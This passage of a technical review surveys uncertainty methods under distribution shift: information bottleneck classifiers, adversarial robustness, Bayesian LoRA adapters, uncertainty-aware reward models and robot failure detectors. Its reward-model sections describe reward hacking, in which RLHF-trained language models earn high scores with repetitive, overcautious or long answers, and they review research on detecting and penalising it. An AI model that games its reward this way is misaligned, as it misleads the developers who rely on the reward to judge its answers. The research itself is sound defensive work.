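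Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, make the weights of both the encoder and the decoder uncertain to address a failure of the ordinary VAE. When they trained an ordinary VAE on handwritten digits with a two-dimensional code, the decoder's predicted variance was smallest far from the data, because nothing in training controls how the variance network extrapolates.

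Their model is a plain autoencoder. Each set of weights gives exactly one code and one reconstruction for each input, so all the uncertainty comes from the weights. They first tried a Laplace approximation around a trained autoencoder. Its uncertainty grew with distance from the data and detected OOD inputs well, but it was poorly calibrated on familiar images. Bayes by Backprop was too brittle to train, although Glazunov and Zarras later got it to work for a VAE decoder.

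Miani and colleagues then built the Laplace approximation into training. At each step they draw weights from the current Gaussian, move its mean to improve the reconstruction, and update its precision matrix H:

$$H \leftarrow (1-\alpha)H + J^{\top}J$$

J contains the derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the weights. This reportedly produced well-calibrated uncertainty in both codes and reconstructions. However, if every step adds a similar amount G, H settles at G/α, so the user's choice of α controls the width of the Gaussian, and a larger training set would not necessarily narrow it.

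*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more recent weight posterior, designed for neural networks in general. It separates the directions in weight space that affect the training loss from those that don't, and learns one spread for each group. Along the directions that don't affect the loss, the ELBO pulls the spread towards the prior's. Decoders sampled this way could differ strongly on unfamiliar codes while giving similar outputs on familiar ones, as detection requires. But averaging their outputs could make reconstructions worse under shift, just as undetermined weights worsened HMC's predictions.

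## Does a random latent code make a classifier more robust?

A random latent code can also be used inside a classifier, to help it withstand a shift rather than detect one. The network turns an image into a noisy code and predicts the label from that code alone. In theory, the noise makes the classifier ignore details that don't help to predict the label, so changes to those details should do less harm. In experiments, such classifiers have handled corrupted images somewhat better than ordinary classifiers have. They also seemed to resist deliberate attacks, but much of that resistance disappeared under stronger attacks.

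### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made an older idea, the information bottleneck, practical for neural networks. With X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the code, the goal is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards codes that predict the label, and the second charges a price β for everything that the code reveals about the image. A code can't contain more information about the label than about the image, so for β ≥ 1 the best choice is a code that contains nothing.

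Neither term has a usable formula for images, so Alemi and colleagues replaced both with variational bounds. The resulting loss for one training example is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[-\ln p(y \mid z)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder. The second is the divergence term of a VAE. If the decoder predicted the image x instead of the label y, and β were 1, the loss would be the negative ELBO. Because a VAE is trained to rebuild the image, its code has to retain whatever helps with that, including the background, while a bottleneck classifier's code only needs to retain what predicts the label.

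Suppose there are two equally common classes, and one coordinate of the code has a mean of 3 for the first class and −3 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. Using this coordinate reduces the classification loss from 0.693 nats to less than 0.005. Its divergence from the prior is 4.5 nats, which adds only 0.045 to the loss if β is 0.01. A second coordinate that encodes a light or dark background in the same way also adds 0.045. If the background is unrelated to the label, this second coordinate doesn't reduce the classification loss, so training moves its means to zero and the code loses the information about the background. Without noise, the encoder could store the background in the tenth decimal place of the first coordinate, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides such small differences.

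On handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, because the code could no longer carry the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten classes apart. With β at 0.001, the error rate was 1.13 per cent, compared with 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a bottleneck classifier on features from an existing network. With β at 0.01, the code contained about 45 bits per image and accuracy was 80.1 per cent, compared with over 10,000 bits and 78.9 per cent with β at 0. The existing network's own classifier was slightly more accurate than both, at 80.4 per cent.

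### The divergence as a warning signal

The divergence term also scores each new image. The score is large when the encoder assigns the image an unusual code, and unlike the classifier's entropy, it doesn't depend on how certain the label is. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested this score on FashionMNIST with a code of only three numbers. They replaced the standard Gaussian p(z) with a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians, so the divergence measured how far a code lay from the regions occupied by the training images.

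The table gives AUROCs for separating ordinary clothing images from four kinds of unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, entropy at T = 100 | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Clothing, upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
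| Clothing, mirrored | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |

The divergence beats the ordinary network's entropy in every row, and the two networks have almost the same accuracy (92.8 and 92.9 per cent). But dividing the ordinary network's outputs by a temperature of 100 does better on noise and upside-down clothing. Such a high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the result is useful as a detection score but not for calibration. All the scores are weak on mirrored clothing, partly because a mirrored shirt still looks like a normal shirt. The divergence did rise markedly for mirrored shoes, which nearly always point left in the training data.

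The divergence was worse than entropy at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images (AUROC 0.847 versus 0.912). The two scores measure different things. One handbag with an unusually long handle had a high divergence, but the network classified it correctly with high confidence. Other images had ordinary codes but fell between two classes.

The bottleneck network was also better calibrated than the ordinary one, which was overconfident. However, neither network had any other regularisation, so the comparison doesn't show that a bottleneck calibrates better than standard regularisers do. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) confirmed on the same dataset that the divergence detects unfamiliar images better than the classifier's entropy does, at every bottleneck strength tested.

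### Natural corruptions

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* also changes what the penalty measures. Instead of charging for all information about the image, it charges only for information beyond the label, I(Z;X | Y). In practice, each class has its own Gaussian with a learned mean μ_y, and the penalty is the divergence from that Gaussian. If both Gaussians have a variance of 1 in every direction, this is

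$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

where f(x) is the mean code. The penalty pulls the codes of each class together. Its weight is e^(−ρ), so a lower ρ means a tighter bottleneck.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, applied this method to ImageNet. They tested the networks on 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities. These are the error rates of a ResNet-50 trained without strong data augmentation:

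| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3 | 65.4 |
| Frost | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Motion blur | 66.3 | 64.5 |

The bottleneck reduced errors, especially under noise, but they remained very high. Data augmentation reduced them more. With an automatic augmentation method and no bottleneck, the error under Gaussian noise was 59.8 per cent. On images with added snow, the error was 74.5 per cent with neither method, 68.3 per cent with augmentation alone and 65.4 per cent with both. Fischer and Alemi trained ten bottleneck networks for each ordinary one and reported the most accurate of the ten on clean images, which slightly favours the bottleneck.

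On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi compared a loose bottleneck (ρ = 5) with a tight one (ρ = 0). The corruption error, relative to that of a reference network, was 61.2 for the loose one and 52.0 for the tight one. This is a large difference, but they also say that none of their 25 main CIFAR-10 networks trained successfully with ρ below 1, so it is unclear how the ρ = 0 network differed from the others. Their data augmentation also included brightness and contrast changes, which are two of the corruptions in the test.

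Both networks use random codes only in training. At test time, they make a single prediction from the mean code, so any gain in robustness must come from what the encoder learned to ignore, not from averaging over codes.

### Changes of domain

There is much less evidence about changes of domain. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) studied a bottleneck penalty combined with invariant risk minimisation, which trains on several environments and looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them. On coloured handwritten digits, a stronger penalty brought calibration on shifted data closer to calibration on familiar data. The paper attributes this to simpler features, which make the network less overconfident. The finding concerns calibration, not accuracy, and because the method also used several environments,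 it doesn't show what a bottleneck could achieve alone.

Suppose a digit's shape predicts its label 75 per cent of the time and its colour predicts it 85 per cent of the time. Shape provides 0.19 bits of information about the label and colour provides 0.39, so a code with room for only one of them will keep colour. If the relation between colour and label reverses after a shift, a classifier based on colour will be right only 15 per cent of the time, while one based on shape will still be right 75 per cent of the time. Training can identify colour as the unstable feature if the data come from several environments in which its reliability differs, but the bottleneck objective does not include information about those differences.

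### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. It is a harder test than natural corruption because it is a worst case. Alemi and colleagues argued that a small perturbation should have difficulty passing through a noisy code. They tested this on ImageNet with an attack designed to make the classifier label 30 images as a soccer ball. The attack succeeded on all 30 images against the ordinary networks but on only 17 against the bottleneck network, where it also needed much larger changes to the pixels. The bottleneck network still misclassified the other 13 images, but as something other than a soccer ball.

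Fischer and Alemi reported stronger results on CIFAR-10. Several of their bottleneck networks withstood attacks better than a network trained on adversarial examples, and lost no accuracy on clean images.

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found that earlier tests had overestimated these models' robustness. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change to the image. The loss surface of a bottleneck network is flat or irregular around many images, so the gradient gives little guidance. This problem, called gradient obfuscation, makes weak attacks fail even though harmful changes exist nearby.

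One of their clues came from a test on digits. The attack could change pixels enough to turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier should have scored above 10 per cent. Some bottleneck networks scored higher, which means the attack had missed much more effective changes. When Korshunova and colleagues repeated a stronger attack from many starting points, accuracy fell to zero.

The published result on CIFAR-10 for the network trained on adversarial examples is 45.8 per cent. Some ordinary networks with no defence scored higher than that under the weaker attack, but all the ordinary networks scored zero under a set of stronger attacks. The bottleneck networks varied greatly between training runs, and the best reached 15.8 per cent under the stronger attacks. Korshunova and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a bottleneck gives any real protection.

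*The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for images and film reviews. It compares three kinds of bottleneck, including a new one that also discourages overconfident predictions. Most of the bottleneck models were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on clean data but significantly more robust to the attacks. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because one of the two image attacks was the single-step method that had given misleading results in the earlier study.

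### Attacks on Bayesian networks and autoencoders

Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks resist gradient-based attacks. They showed that, in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks, the gradients of networks drawn from the posterior cancel on average in directions where the training data don't vary. For the dead pixels discussed earlier, the posterior over the weights is symmetric around zero, so raising a pixel slightly has exactly the same effect on the average prediction as lowering it by the same amount. The slope at zero is therefore zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the pixel.

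But a zero slope doesn't mean that the prediction is stable. Brightening the digits lights up these pixels, and that alone ruined the accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Feng and colleagues then attacked Bayesian networks directly in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). Fairly simple attacks reduced the accuracy of several approximate posteriors and of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and also evaded detection based on the network's uncertainty. Feng and colleagues traced some earlier claims of robustness to mistakes in the experiments.

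An attack on a VAE usually aims to make the decoder reconstruct a different image. The spread of the code should offer some protection. If a perturbation moves the mean of one coordinate by δ and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, the KL divergence between the old and new code distributions is δ²/(2σ²). For δ = 0.1, this is 0.05 nats when σ = 0.33 but 4.6 nats when σ = 0.033. With the larger σ, the original and perturbed images produce nearly the same range of codes and therefore similar reconstructions.

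Camuto and colleagues made this idea precise in 2021. They called a VAE robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction of the perturbed input is more likely than not to stay within a chosen distance of its reconstruction of the original input. They also derived how large a perturbation can be before this guarantee fails. Willetts and colleagues had found that VAEs trained to keep the coordinates of the code independent were harder to attack but gave worse reconstructions. Applying the same training to a hierarchical VAE recovered much of the lost quality.

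The experimental evidence is again disputed. As Korshunova and colleagues recount, Camuto and colleagues found that VAEs were more robust with a higher β, the weight on the divergence term, but Kuzina and colleagues challenged this using different measures. Cemgil and colleagues pointed out that the training objective controls the encoder only on the training images. A higher β therefore doesn't prevent the encoder from reacting sharply to images just outside that set.

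A VAE that can't withstand an attack may still detect it. Glazunov found that adversarial images tend to be encoded in the same holes in the code space as unfamiliar images. Glazunov's dissertation develops scores that distinguish familiar images, unfamiliar images and two kinds of adversarial image.

### What a bottleneck keeps and drops

The objection by Cemgil and colleagues also applies to bottleneck classifiers. The penalty removes details that varied in the training images without affecting the label, but it doesn't control the response to a change that never occurred in training, such as a new kind of sensor noise. For example, a pixel that is black in every training image adds nothing to the divergence, whatever its weights are. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect robustness to entirely new corruptions, although the ImageNet results show that some robustness can appear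 anyway.

Dropping detail that is irrelevant during training can also do harm. In a system trained to find pedestrians in daylight, reflective strips on clothing may add nothing to what the person's outline already reveals, so a tight bottleneck would discard them. At night, the outline may be invisible and the strips may be the only clue.

A bottleneck also does not reliably make a classifier use only the more robust of two features. Korshunova and colleagues built a problem in which the sign of the first feature always gives the label, while the sign of the second agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time. The first feature ranges from -10 to 10 and the second from -1 to 1, so a much smaller change can flip the sign of the second. The ideal code needs only one bit, the sign of the first feature. The trained bottleneck classifier also used the second feature, and small changes to that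 feature caused errors. They could not determine whether the objective, the approximation or the training procedure caused the problem.

### Classifiers built on VAE codes

Another way to use a random code is to keep the VAE's decoder and classify images by where their codes lie. The label then shapes the code, but the code must also contain enough detail to rebuild the image. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed such a system for railways. Each class has a prototype, a learned point in the code space. If d_k is the distance from an image's code to the prototype of class k, the probability of that class is proportional to

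$$\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d_k}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

These probabilities are not enough to detect every unfamiliar image. A code at distances 1 and 4 from two prototypes gets a confidence of 98 per cent, but a code far from both, at distances 10 and 12, gets over 99.99 per cent. The system therefore computes a score by dividing the distance to the chosen prototype by the sum of the distances to all prototypes, which gives 0.20 for the first code and 0.45 for the second. It also uses reconstruction error as a second score, which can reveal an unfamiliar image whose code looks normal, and flags an image if either score is unusually high.

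The railway data came from a camera on a commuter train. The system had to distinguish people from trains and recognise images that showed neither, which were false alarms from an earlier detection step. It was 99.5 per cent accurate on people and trains, and its AUROC for detecting the false alarms was 0.879. Using the classifier's confidence instead of the distance ratio raised this to 0.888. Only PixMix, a data augmentation method, performed similarly.

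The system did much worse on varied images. The table lists AUROCs for unfamiliar datasets, first those similar to the training data and then those very different from it.

| Trained on | Prototype VAE | Deep ensemble | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.961 / 0.994 | 0.965 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 / 0.906 | 0.906 / 0.932 | 0.905 / 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.653 / 0.742 | 0.827 / 0.807 | 0.799 / 0.822 |
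| ImageNet | 0.696 / 0.801 | – | 0.808 / 0.980 |

On CIFAR-100 it was also only 48.8 per cent accurate, compared with 80.5 per cent for the deep ensemble. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classifying the data and modelling it interfere with each other when they share one code. The railway images are easy to model because their angles, lighting and weather are unusually uniform. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence of how the system would cope with snow or a new camera.

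### Bottlenecks in reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This creates a distribution shift, because the responses gradually move away from those the reward model was trained on. Some of the new responses get high scores without being better, for example by being repetitive or overcautious. Researchers call this reward hacking.

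*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model with an information bottleneck, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended it. The model turns each response into a random code and computes the reward r from the code. For a preferred response with code z_w and a rejected one with code z_l, the loss is

$$-\ln s\bigl(r(z_w) - r(z_l)\bigr) + \beta\,(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l)$$

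where s is the logistic function used earlier and the last two terms are the divergences of the two codes from a standard Gaussian.

Miao and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and asked GPT-4 to compare their responses. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with the bottleneck reward model won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

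| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness: won (%) | Helpfulness: lost (%) | Harmlessness: won (%) | Harmlessness: lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5 | 13.9 | 63.6 | 7.6 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 64.4 | 9.9 | 34.9 | 28.4 |
| Ensemble, average score | 49.2 | 15.3 | 54.3 | 11.8 |

The bottleneck did not always beat the KL penalty, a common safeguard that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to those it had before this training. With a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, the bottleneck version won 29.7 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons against the standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8 per cent.

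The code can also reveal reward hacking during training. Miao and colleagues measure how far a response's code z lies from the codes of responses that the language model gave before this training:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier codes. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the earlier codes varied little. If those codes follow a Gaussian, only 1 per cent of them would exceed the distance beyond which the method flags a response. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were clear outliers in these codes, but not in the features of a standard reward model.

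Subtracting a multiple of this distance from the reward discourages such responses. In the Qwen2.5 harmlessness comparison, this raised the bottleneck version's wins to 33.9 per cent and cut its losses to 27.1 per cent. However, the same penalty would apply to a response that is unusual because it is much better than the earlier ones. GPT-4 supplied both the reward-hacking labels and the quality verdicts, so its biases could affect both results.

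Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a filter that removes features irrelevant to human preferences, and give a bias towards long answers as an example of what can go wrong. But if people chose the longer answer more often in the training data, length helps to predict their choices. Training then favours keeping information about length in the bottleneck, just as it would favour keeping the colour of the digits.

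## Can these methods be used with large pretrained models?

Large language models are too big for most of the methods described so far, so researchers usually make only a small part of the model Bayesian. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, and then they or their customers fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Pretrained models tend to be reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples often makes them overconfident.

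Meta's language model Llama 2 7B has 7 billion weights, so the Hessian for a Laplace approximation over all of them would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Mean-field variational inference needs no such matrix, but it doubles the number of parameters, and standard optimisers store two extra numbers for each parameter. A deep ensemble would require pretraining the model several times.

### Being Bayesian about an adapter

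Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning much lighter. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. Fine-tuning changes only B and A, which form the adapter. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with about 6 million adapter weights in total.

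The Bayesian version puts a posterior over A and B and averages the model's predictions over it. This posterior covers only uncertainty about how the fine-tuning data should change the model. If pretraining left an error in W₀ that the fine-tuning data don't address, the model may give the same wrong answer with every sampled adapter.

### What counts as a shift?

A fine-tuned model has two training distributions, one from pretraining and one from fine-tuning, and a question can be far from one but close to the other. The fine-tuning set is usually known exactly. But pretraining datasets are very large and developers rarely publish them in full, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they contain a given test question or a very similar one.

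This makes many tests of distribution shift hard to interpret. A common one fine-tunes a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and evaluates it on other exam subjects. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that the results mostly reflect what the model learned in pretraining. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent.

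They prefer tasks on which fine-tuning makes a large difference. In one, the model works out the output of a randomly generated logic circuit, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7 to 84.2 per cent. The experimenter can create a shift by training on circuit diagrams and testing on the equivalent formulas. Models performed well under that shift, but not when trained on formulas and tested on diagrams.

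### Laplace or variational training

Yang and colleagues fine-tune an adapter in the usual way and then fit a Laplace approximation around it. Even 6 million weights are too many for a full Hessian, so they use KFAC. One of KFAC's two matrices per layer is still as large as W₀, so they have to compress it. They make predictions with the linear approximation of the network, so the variance of the outputs depends on the question.

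The Laplace-LoRA method added only 1 to 5 per cent to the memory needed for fine-tuning. Prediction is more demanding. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Laplace-LoRA has to compute gradients through the whole model for each test input.

Variational methods learn the spread of the adapter weights during fine-tuning. *BLoB* (2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to adapters. It gives each entry of A an independent Gaussian and keeps a single value for each entry of B, so it learns 32,768 spreads for the matrix above. ScalaBL, the method from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation*, places a random vector of length 8 between B and A, so it learns only 8 spreads. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also works at the level of the adapter's ranks, randomly masking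 some of them. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds as much noise to a finished adapter as it can without noticeably harming performance.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) lists not relying on a quadratic approximation of the loss as an advantage of variational training. However, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) notes that Laplace-LoRA and BLoB don't improve accuracy much over ordinary adapters, and that accuracy trades off against calibration.

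### Bayesian-LoRA under small and large shifts

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random, each controlled by a 9 × 9 random matrix. The method draws this small matrix from a Gaussian, transforms it with a normalising flow (an invertible network), and expands the result to the size of A or B with some added noise. Training maximises an ELBO.

The model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. It was tested under small shifts, using the two ARC sets of science questions, and under large shifts, using four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The table gives expected calibration errors.

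| Method | OpenBookQA (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.098 | 0.222 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 0.164 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.239 | 0.176 |
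| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.129 |

Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated on familiar questions and under small shifts, while Bayesian-LoRA was better on three of the four large shifts. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because a correction made after training is a fixed rescaling, which no longer fits when the data change a lot. That explanation applies to temperature scaling but not to Laplace-LoRA, whose variance changes with the input. Temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA also both did better than Bayesian-LoRA on engineering.

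The ranking depends on how one tunes the Laplace approximation. In their main results, which used no validation set, Yang and colleagues reported Laplace-LoRA errors of 0.088 on ARC-Challenge and 0.255 on engineering. Bayesian-LoRA would have beaten those main results under all six shifts.

Most of the other baseline figures under shift are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so Lin and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. The row for the ordinary adapter seems to mix two versions of the model. It lists an error of 0.222 on ARC-Challenge and 0.098 on familiar questions, but in the earlier paper the version with 0.222 on ARC-Challenge had 0.161 on familiar questions. Lin and colleagues also attached their adapters to partly different layers and trained with label smoothing, which by itself discourages extreme confidence. Some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage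 may come from these choices.

Bayesian-LoRA was better calibrated, but its answers on unfamiliar subjects were still poor. On law, it was 37.9 per cent accurate, compared with 37.4 per cent for the ordinary adapter. Its log score of −1.42 was the best of any method, but worse than the −1.39 it would have scored by giving all four options equal probability.

The method took 23 per cent longer to train than an ordinary adapter and needed almost no extra memory. With four samples, prediction took 2.8 times as long, compared with 4.4 times for Laplace-LoRA and 6.3 for BLoB with the same number of samples.

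### A broader comparison

Samplawski and colleagues compared adapter methods on newer models from the Qwen3 family. They did not include Bayesian-LoRA. Some of them had developed ScalaBL, one of the methods compared, so the comparison is not entirely independent. The table shows calibration errors for two small models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The columns for shifted questions average the results on MMLU questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

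| Method | 0.6 billion weights: familiar | 0.6 billion weights: shifted | 1.7 billion weights: familiar | 1.7 billion weights: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.237 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.056 | 0.142 | 0.042 | 0.139 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.233 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.122 | 0.222 | 0.049 | 0.174 |
| BLoB | 0.052 | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.167 |
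| ScalaBL | 0.046 | 0.148 | 0.044 | 0.143 |

Temperature scaling did about as well as the best Bayesian methods, even under shift. It barely helped the blood-cell classifiers described at the start, perhaps because those were almost perfectly calibrated on familiar images, so the fitted temperature had little to correct. These adapters are overconfident on familiar questions too, and a temperature that fixes this also lowers their confidence on unfamiliar ones.

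The ensembles are surprisingly weak, perhaps because their members are too similar. All ten share pretrained weights, and their adapters were trained on the same questions. Seligmann and colleagues suspected a similar cause when their ensembles of a small language model failed.

Samplawski and colleagues asked an 8-billion-weight model questions about medical scans while adding increasing noise to the images. Every method lost a lot of accuracy. At the strongest noise level, the ordinary adapter still had low entropy on its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

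Bayesian adapters helped most when data were scarce. The differences between the methods largely disappeared as the number of training examples in a common-sense reasoning task grew from 160 to 10,234. In active learning, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved better log scores than ordinary adapters. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They also found that Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory at prediction time than the other methods, especially with larger models.

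### Uncertain about the words or about the facts?

In the question tests above, the model only chooses from a short list. Yang and colleagues take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D (a token is a word or part of a word) and check whether the model gave the right one a high probability. Each token stands for a complete answer, so these probabilities show how uncertain the model is about the answer itself.

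In a free-form answer, a token's probability is not the probability that the answer is correct. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris" 40 per cent of the time, "The capital" 35 per cent and "It is" 25 per cent. It is then very uncertain about the first token but not about the capital. If most texts repeat a popular misconception, a model can also be right to predict those words with high confidence, even though the claim is false.

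Lin and colleagues also tested Bayesian-LoRA on predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles. On the 5 per cent of tokens where the ordinary model was least certain, it reduced the calibration error by about a fifth. Its probabilities for the next token were therefore more reliable, but the test didn't measure whether statements were true. On mathematics problems, using a model with 14 billion weights, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the calibration error of the written reasoning from 0.122 to 0.058. Its final answers were right only 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

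One alternative is to sample several complete answers and check whether they agree in meaning. Differences in wording then don't count as disagreement, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look certain.

### Reward models that distrust unfamiliar answers

Reward hacking can happen even if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several answers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) explains that a reward model is most likely to overrate poor answers where it has little training data. If 100 answers are equally good and the scoring errors follow a standard Gaussian, the chosen answer's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high.

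The bottleneck reward models described earlier penalise unusual codes. Ensembles and Bayesian reward models instead lower an answer's reward when the estimate of that reward is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains several adapters on one reward model, while *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a single model to output a mean and a spread for each reward.

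Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual penalties from one formula. If r is the uncertain reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty on the language model, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

This approaches the average reward as β becomes very large, and the lowest reward from any member as β approaches zero. If the rewards are Gaussian, it equals mean − variance/(2β).

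Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. Its average reward is 1.2, so it beats a familiar answer that gets a reward of 1 from all ten. The table shows how caution changes the suspicious answer's reward.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

With β = 1, the familiar answer scores best under both rules. With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below any that the ensemble members predicted, because these rewards are far from Gaussian. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five members, the estimate's typical error is 71 per cent.

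This caution comes from imagining an adversary who can lower the rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so. Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify it. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem reverses the signs and raises the reward of uncertain answers.

Hahami and colleagues provide theory but no experiments. They cite Coste and colleagues, who found that cautious ensembles reduced reward hacking, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensemble members can share the same faults. An answer that every member overrates therefore gets no penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that a very conservative rule can reduce performance. The ensemble that performed worse than the bottleneck reward model of Miao and colleagues applied no penalty for disagreement, so that result is little evidence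 about cautious rules.

### Robot policies

Some robots use a pretrained vision-language model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect when one such model, π0.5, meets unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, they added noise, colour changes, blur or black patches to the camera images partway through a task.

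They argue that a VAE or another density-based detector memorises the tasks it was trained on. They instead detect stalled progress with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations that estimates what fraction of the task remains. The detector compares this estimate with the time elapsed. If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the probe estimates that 80 per cent remains after 10 seconds, the robot is 30 percentage points behind schedule.

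The table gives AUROCs on tasks used to train the detectors and on held-out tasks. The policy had been fine-tuned on both sets of tasks. Mahalanobis distance is the covariance-scaled distance that Miao and colleagues used to flag reward hacking, and SAFE-MLP is a small network trained on labelled examples of normal and disturbed runs.

| Detector | Each planning step: known tasks | Each planning step: held-out tasks | Whole run: known tasks | Whole run: held-out tasks |
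|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |
| Progress probe | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |

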